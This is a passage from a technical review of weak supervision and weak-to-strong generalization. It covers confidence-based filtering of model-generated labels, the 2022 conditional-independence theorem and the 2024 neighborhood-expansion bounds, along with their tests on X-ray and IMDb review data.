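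Confidence was a poor guide in other studies too. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa on labels from Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the labels about which Qwen2.5 was least certain with human labels, which should help more than discarding them. Yet accuracy did not improve on three of four datasets. On political manifestos, it fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. They then queried Qwen2.5 several times with different examples in the prompt and replaced the labels that changed, which raised accuracy on the manifestos to 81.6%. Lu and Smith don't report how many labels this replaced, so part of the improvement may come from using more human labels. For image classification, *CARPRT* (2026) found that filtering a vision-language model's pseudolabels by confidence or entropy brought only small and inconsistent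 gains.

Several newer methods try to make use of the examples that a filter would discard:

- *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) first trains the student on questions that the teacher answers consistently. The student then labels the discarded questions, and a second filter removes its less certain answers.
- *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the student already knows an answer. If so, the student learns from its own label, and otherwise from the teacher's label after smoothing it over a graph.
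- *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) looks up the nearest neighbors of each suspect example among the examples with more trustworthy labels. It keeps one or two likely labels with their probabilities, which is less risky than relabeling by a simple majority of neighbors.

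## From independent views to neighborhoods: the theory of 2022 and 2024

The 2022 paper also contains a theorem about when a smaller, cleaner training set should give a better classifier than a larger one. The theorem covers a special case in which the labeling functions and the end model use different information about each example.

### Rules that read notes, a model that sees X-rays

Lang and colleagues base this case on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, whose weak labels come from radiologists' notes. The rules use only the note, and the end model uses only the X-ray. The note and the X-ray are two "views" of the same patient.

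The theorem assumes conditional independence of the views. Once the true label is known, the note gives no further information about the X-ray. With $X^{(0)}$ for the note and $X^{(1)}$ for the X-ray, this means that for any sets $A$ and $B$,

$$P(X^{(0)} \in A,\, X^{(1)} \in B \mid Y) = P(X^{(0)} \in A \mid Y)\; P(X^{(1)} \in B \mid Y).$$

Suppose a rule outputs "pneumonia" whenever a patient's note contains that word. It mislabels every patient whose radiologist wrote "no sign of pneumonia". Under conditional independence, the X-rays of the healthy patients it mislabels look no different from those of other healthy patients. For a model that sees only X-rays, the errors are random within each class, and so fairly harmless.

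Real notes and X-rays probably violate the assumption. A severe case of pneumonia is likely to be easier to see on the X-ray and to lead to a more definite note, so the two views stay related even among patients with the same true label. Lang and colleagues call the assumption very restrictive.

### From disagreement to true error

The theorem uses two error rates. The first, α, is the share of positive pseudolabels that are wrong, and the second, γ, is the share of negative pseudolabels that are wrong:

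$$\alpha = P(Y=0 \mid \hat Y=1), \qquad \gamma = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=0).$$

It measures a classifier by its balanced error, which is the average of its error rates on truly positive examples (the false negative rate, FNR) and truly negative examples (the false positive rate, FPR). Replacing the true labels with pseudolabels gives a second balanced error, which requires no true labels to estimate.

Consider the patients with a positive pseudolabel. A share 1 − α of them really are positive, and the classifier $f$ wrongly outputs "negative" for these at its usual rate, FNR. The other patients are negative, and it correctly outputs "negative" for them at the rate 1 − FPR. Conditional independence is what justifies using the usual rates here. The same reasoning for negative pseudolabels gives a second equation:

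$$P(f=0 \mid \hat Y=1) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{FNR} + \alpha\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

$$P(f=1 \mid \hat Y=0) = (1-\gamma)\,\text{FPR} + \gamma\,(1-\text{FNR})$$

Averaging the two equations and solving for the true balanced error gives

$$\text{err}_{bal}(f,Y) = \frac{\text{err}_{bal}(f,\hat Y) - \frac{\alpha+\gamma}{2}}{1-\alpha-\gamma}.$$

If α and γ are both 0.2, a perfect classifier has a balanced error of 20% on the pseudolabels, and a classifier with 26% on the pseudolabels has a true balanced error of 10%. As long as α + γ is below 1, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the pseudolabels also has the lowest true balanced error. The formula behind these numbers comes from earlier work on random label noise, and Lang and colleagues proved that it still holds when rules can abstain.

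### How much data selection can afford to discard

A finite training set gives only an estimate of how often a classifier disagrees with the pseudolabels, and dividing by 1 − α − γ magnifies any mistake in that estimate. The 2022 bound expresses this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{err}_{bal}(\hat f,Y) - \text{err}_{bal}(f^*,Y) \le \tilde O\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{VC(\mathcal F)+\log\frac1\delta}{N\,m}}\right).$$

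Here $\hat f$ is the trained classifier, $f^*$ is the best classifier in the family $\mathcal F$, and $VC(\mathcal F)$ measures how flexible the family is. $N$ is the expected number of examples with a pseudolabel, and $m$ is the share of those pseudolabels that belong to the rarer class. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. With everything else fixed, the bound is proportional to $1/((1-\alpha-\gamma)\sqrt N)$.

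Selection reduces $N$ to β$N$. If it also reduces the error rates to $\tilde\alpha$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and leaves the class balance unchanged, the bound improves when

$$\beta > \left(\frac{1-\alpha-\gamma}{1-\tilde\alpha-\tilde\gamma}\right)^2.$$

For example, if selection cuts both error rates from 0.2 to 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.6/0.8)², or 0.5625, so selection improves the bound only if it keeps more than about 56% of the pseudolabeled examples. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

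| α and γ before selection | α and γ after selection | Share that selection must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | more than 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | more than 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | more than 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | more than 79% |

Selection can discard far more data when the labels are bad to begin with. Changes in class balance also matter. If the rarer class falls from 50% to 40% of the pseudolabels, the threshold in the 0.2 row rises from 56% to 70%. These figures come from comparing two upper limits on the error. The actual errors may behave differently, so the figures are not a recipe for choosing β.

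### What the 2022 theorem leaves out

With unlimited data, the bound falls to zero with or without subset selection. In this theory, wrong labels only slow down learning, so selection has no lasting advantage. For text, where the rules and the end model usually use the same words, the main benefit may be removing repeated errors that more data would never correct, and the theory leaves this out. The experiments also suggest that a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the benefit, since selection helped much more on the large Yelp dataset than on the small YouTube one.

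The proof also requires the filter to use only the rules' view. A filter that compared X-rays would tend to keep patients whose X-rays look typical of their label, so the remaining X-rays would no longer be a random sample of their class. The main experiments used the same representation for the filter and the end model, so the theorem does not cover them. Lang and colleagues suggest that independence might hold roughly for text if the end model's representation is "suitably orthogonal" to the input, but they don't test this.

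A more technical problem is that each example's cut statistic depends on the rest of the training set, so the selected examples are not independent of one another. The proof avoids this by scoring each example against a separate reference sample and keeping it if its score would put it in the best fraction β of that sample. The experiments instead scored examples against the training set itself.

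The biggest gap in the theory concerns examples on which every rule abstains. Under conditional independence, the covered X-rays in each class are a random sample of all X-rays in that class, so a model that does well on them also does well on the rest. But reviews that contain "good" or "bad" are not a random sample of all reviews. In 2022, Lang and colleagues wrote that no theory explained why end models still perform well on uncovered examples.

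### A theory based on neighbors

The same three researchers took up this question in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which was partly funded by an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant. By then the question had become relevant to AI safety, because people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns and others (2023) had found that GPT-4, trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed it, according to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024).

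Lang and colleagues distinguish pseudolabel correction, where the student is more accurate than its pseudolabels on the covered examples, from coverage expansion, where it performs well on the uncovered ones. They show that an earlier bound, from the FlyingSquid paper, accounts for neither effect. In a simple case where the teacher mislabels a share α of the covered examples in each class, the bound on the student's error on covered examples is 4α(1 − α), or 64% for a teacher with a 20% error rate. The bound also counts every uncovered example as an error, which is worse than guessing.

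In the new theory, the neighborhood of an example is a set of similar examples, such as all fluent paraphrases of a review. A student is robust on an example if it gives the example and all its neighbors the same label.

Expansion describes how two groups of examples are connected. Groups $A$ and $B$ satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every set $U$ that makes up more than a share q of $B$ has enough neighbors in $A$:

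$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B).$$

Let $B$ be the correctly labeled negative reviews and $A$ the mislabeled ones. If $c$ is 0.5, a set containing 80% of the correctly labeled reviews must have more than 40% of the mislabeled ones among its neighbors. The condition only has to hold for sets that a student from the chosen family could produce, such as the reviews it labels both correctly and robustly.

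Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher that labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It mislabels a review that calls watching a film "an incredible burden", but correctly labels a paraphrase that says "a horrible burden". A student that gives both the same label cannot match the teacher on both. If it copies the error, it also gets the paraphrase wrong and disagrees with the teacher there. The general argument has four steps:

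1. Training makes the student agree with most pseudolabels, so it is right on most correctly labeled examples.
2. Because of expansion, these examples have many mislabeled neighbors.
3. A robust student gives those neighbors the same label, which is their true label.
4. The student therefore corrects at least a certain share of the teacher's errors.

The rest is counting. Let e be the share of pseudolabels with which the student disagrees, α the teacher's error rate, and u the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects. Some of the disagreements, αu in total, are corrections, and the other e − αu are new mistakes. The student also repeats α(1 − u) of the teacher's errors. With two possible labels, its true error is therefore

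$$(e - \alpha u) + \alpha(1-u) = e + \alpha(1-2u).$$

Expansion gives a lower limit on u. Substituting it gives the paper's bound for a fully robust student:

$$\text{true error} \le \frac{e - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1-2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}.$$

The bound applies to each true class separately. It can be well below α when c is large and the student agrees with most of the pseudolabels.

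A similar argument explains coverage expansion. If a student treats neighbors alike and makes many mistakes on uncovered reviews, it also makes mistakes on their correctly labeled neighbors. Training discourages those mistakes because they disagree with the pseudolabels, so it can also limit errors on the uncovered reviews.

### The test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb reviews with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule, which labels only 6% of the reviews. One student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. The other was given only the set of words in each review. The table gives each student's test accuracy as a percentage.

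| | Covered, negative | Covered, positive | Uncovered, negative | Uncovered, positive | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | no labels | no labels | – |
| Word-based student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The word-based student reproduced the teacher's labels exactly and classified every uncovered review as negative. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% overall, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

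To measure expansion, the researchers needed neighbors with different pseudolabels. They used a paraphrase model to rewrite each review without either keyword, then had GPT-4 rewrite the result with the opposite of the original keyword. They used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the sentiment had not changed.

For negative reviews, c was 0.848, α was 0.11 and the student disagreed with 12% of the pseudolabels. This makes c′ about 0.862, and the bound is

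$$\frac{0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.725}{1 - 2 \times 0.862 \times 0.11} \approx 0.05.$$

The observed error was 0.04, well below the teacher's 0.11. For positive reviews, c was 0.497, α was 0.33 and the student disagreed with 29% of the pseudolabels. The bound is then 0.37, above the teacher's error rate, so it does not predict any correction. The observed error was 0.35, slightly worse than the teacher's.

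These errors come from the worst of five training runs. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of the covered positive reviews and the teacher on 67.1%, but the student's accuracy varied by several points between runs. The experiment therefore shows clear correction for negative reviews, but the correction for positive reviews is uncertain.

The bounds for uncovered reviews were looser, at 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, while the worst observed errors were 0.16 and 0.29. Both bounds are still better than guessing. They rely on uncovered reviews having enough mislabeled neighbors as well as enough correctly labeled ones. A simpler theorem in the paper needs only the correctly labeled neighbors, but with the same measurements it would give bounds of about 0.84 and 0.58, which are useless for a task with two labels.

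All these calculations leave out a term for reviews on which the student is not robust, and including it would raise the bounds. For covered negative reviews, the bound would stay below the teacher's error rate as long as the student was robust on about three quarters of them. The paper also proves versions of the bounds for students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors. This assumption is more realistic but requires a stronger form of expansion.

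The measured values of c are uncertain too. Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so the researchers trained five students on random subsets of the data and took the lowest value they found. Another set may expand even less, which would make the true bound higher. The test also covers only one dataset and one pair of keywords, and measuring expansion this way requires true labels.

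### How the two theories are connected

The 2024 paper cites the 2022 bound as a special case that it recovers, along with a 1998 result on co-training by Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell. To see the connection, call two patients neighbors if their X-rays are identical. A student that sees only X-rays must give neighbors the same label, so it is automatically robust. Conditional independence makes c = 1 and q = 0, because any set of X-rays is equally common among correctly labeled and mislabeled patients in the same class. Then c′ is also 1, and the 2024 bound becomes

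$$\frac{e-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}.$$

The 2022 formula takes the same form when α and γ are equal, but the two papers define their error rates differently. In 2022, α is the share of positive *pseudolabels* that are wrong. In 2024, the error rate is the share of covered examples in a *true class* that have a wrong pseudolabel. Suppose the rules cover 100 sick patients and 900 healthy ones, and mislabel 10% of each group. The 2024 error rate is 10% for both classes. But 90 of the 180 positive pseudolabels are wrong, so the 2022 α is 50%, while γ is about 1%.

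The 2024 theorems also don't include the size of the training set. They relate the student's true error to its disagreement with the teacher over the whole population, and the paper leaves finite-sample effects to standard methods. So only the 2022 theorem includes the trade-off between β and the error rates.

The cut statistic and expansion both involve neighbors with different pseudolabels. The cut statistic is a way to select examples from a training sample, while expansion is a property of the whole population that helps explain what a student learns.

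The two ideas can even conflict. The filter is likely to discard a mislabeled example with many correctly labeled neighbors, but a robust student is likely to correct that example by itself. The errors that remain after filtering may be the hardest to correct. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses the 2024 theorems to justify filtering, on the grounds that it reduces α. This argument works if c stays about the same. With α and e at 0.2 and c at 0.8, the bound is 10%. If filtering halves α and e, the bound falls to 4.4%, but if it also halves c, the bound rises to 12.6%. The 2024 theory therefore doesn't settle whether selection helps.

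The citation links the papers mathematically, but it doesn't show that the question left open in 2022 prompted the later work. *Learning from Weak Supervision*, Lang's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, develops a theoretical framework and then training methods, but its abstract doesn't explain how one paper led to the other.

### Related and rival explanations

Wei and others had already used expansion in 2020 to explain self-training. Applied to weak supervision, their main bound requires coverage of at least two thirds, far more than the 6% in the IMDb test. A version for covered examples alone requires expansion of 0.49, but Lang and colleagues measured only 0.32 for positive reviews. The 2024 bound needs expansion in the other direction, from correctly labeled examples to mislabeled ones, and applies whenever that expansion is above zero.

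Other researchers explain weak-to-strong generalization without neighborhoods. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) builds on the geometric approach of Charikar and colleagues, in which the student's gain over its teacher depends on how much the two disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for regression, where under certain assumptions the student beats the teacher by at least the amount of their disagreement. For classification, it finds that a poor teacher limits the student and that training too long makes the student copy the teacher's errors. In the 2024 theory, by contrast, disagreement helps only where the teacher is wrong.

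*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* proves that, in a simplified model with Gaussian data, a student can learn successfully even from labels close to random guesses. Lang and colleagues assume expansion but nothing about the shape of the data distribution.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a less optimistic result. In its framework, a student trained directly on weak labels does not converge to the right answer even with unlimited data. The 2022 theorem gives the opposite result because conditional independence makes the teacher's errors random relative to the student's view of the data. When the errors are systematic relative to that view, more data may not be enough.

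At least one paper has tried to apply the 2024 bound outside text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) uses it for a model that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The model made fewer errors than the automatic labels it learned from. The calculated bound held, but at 0.32 it was nearly twice the observed error of 0.17.
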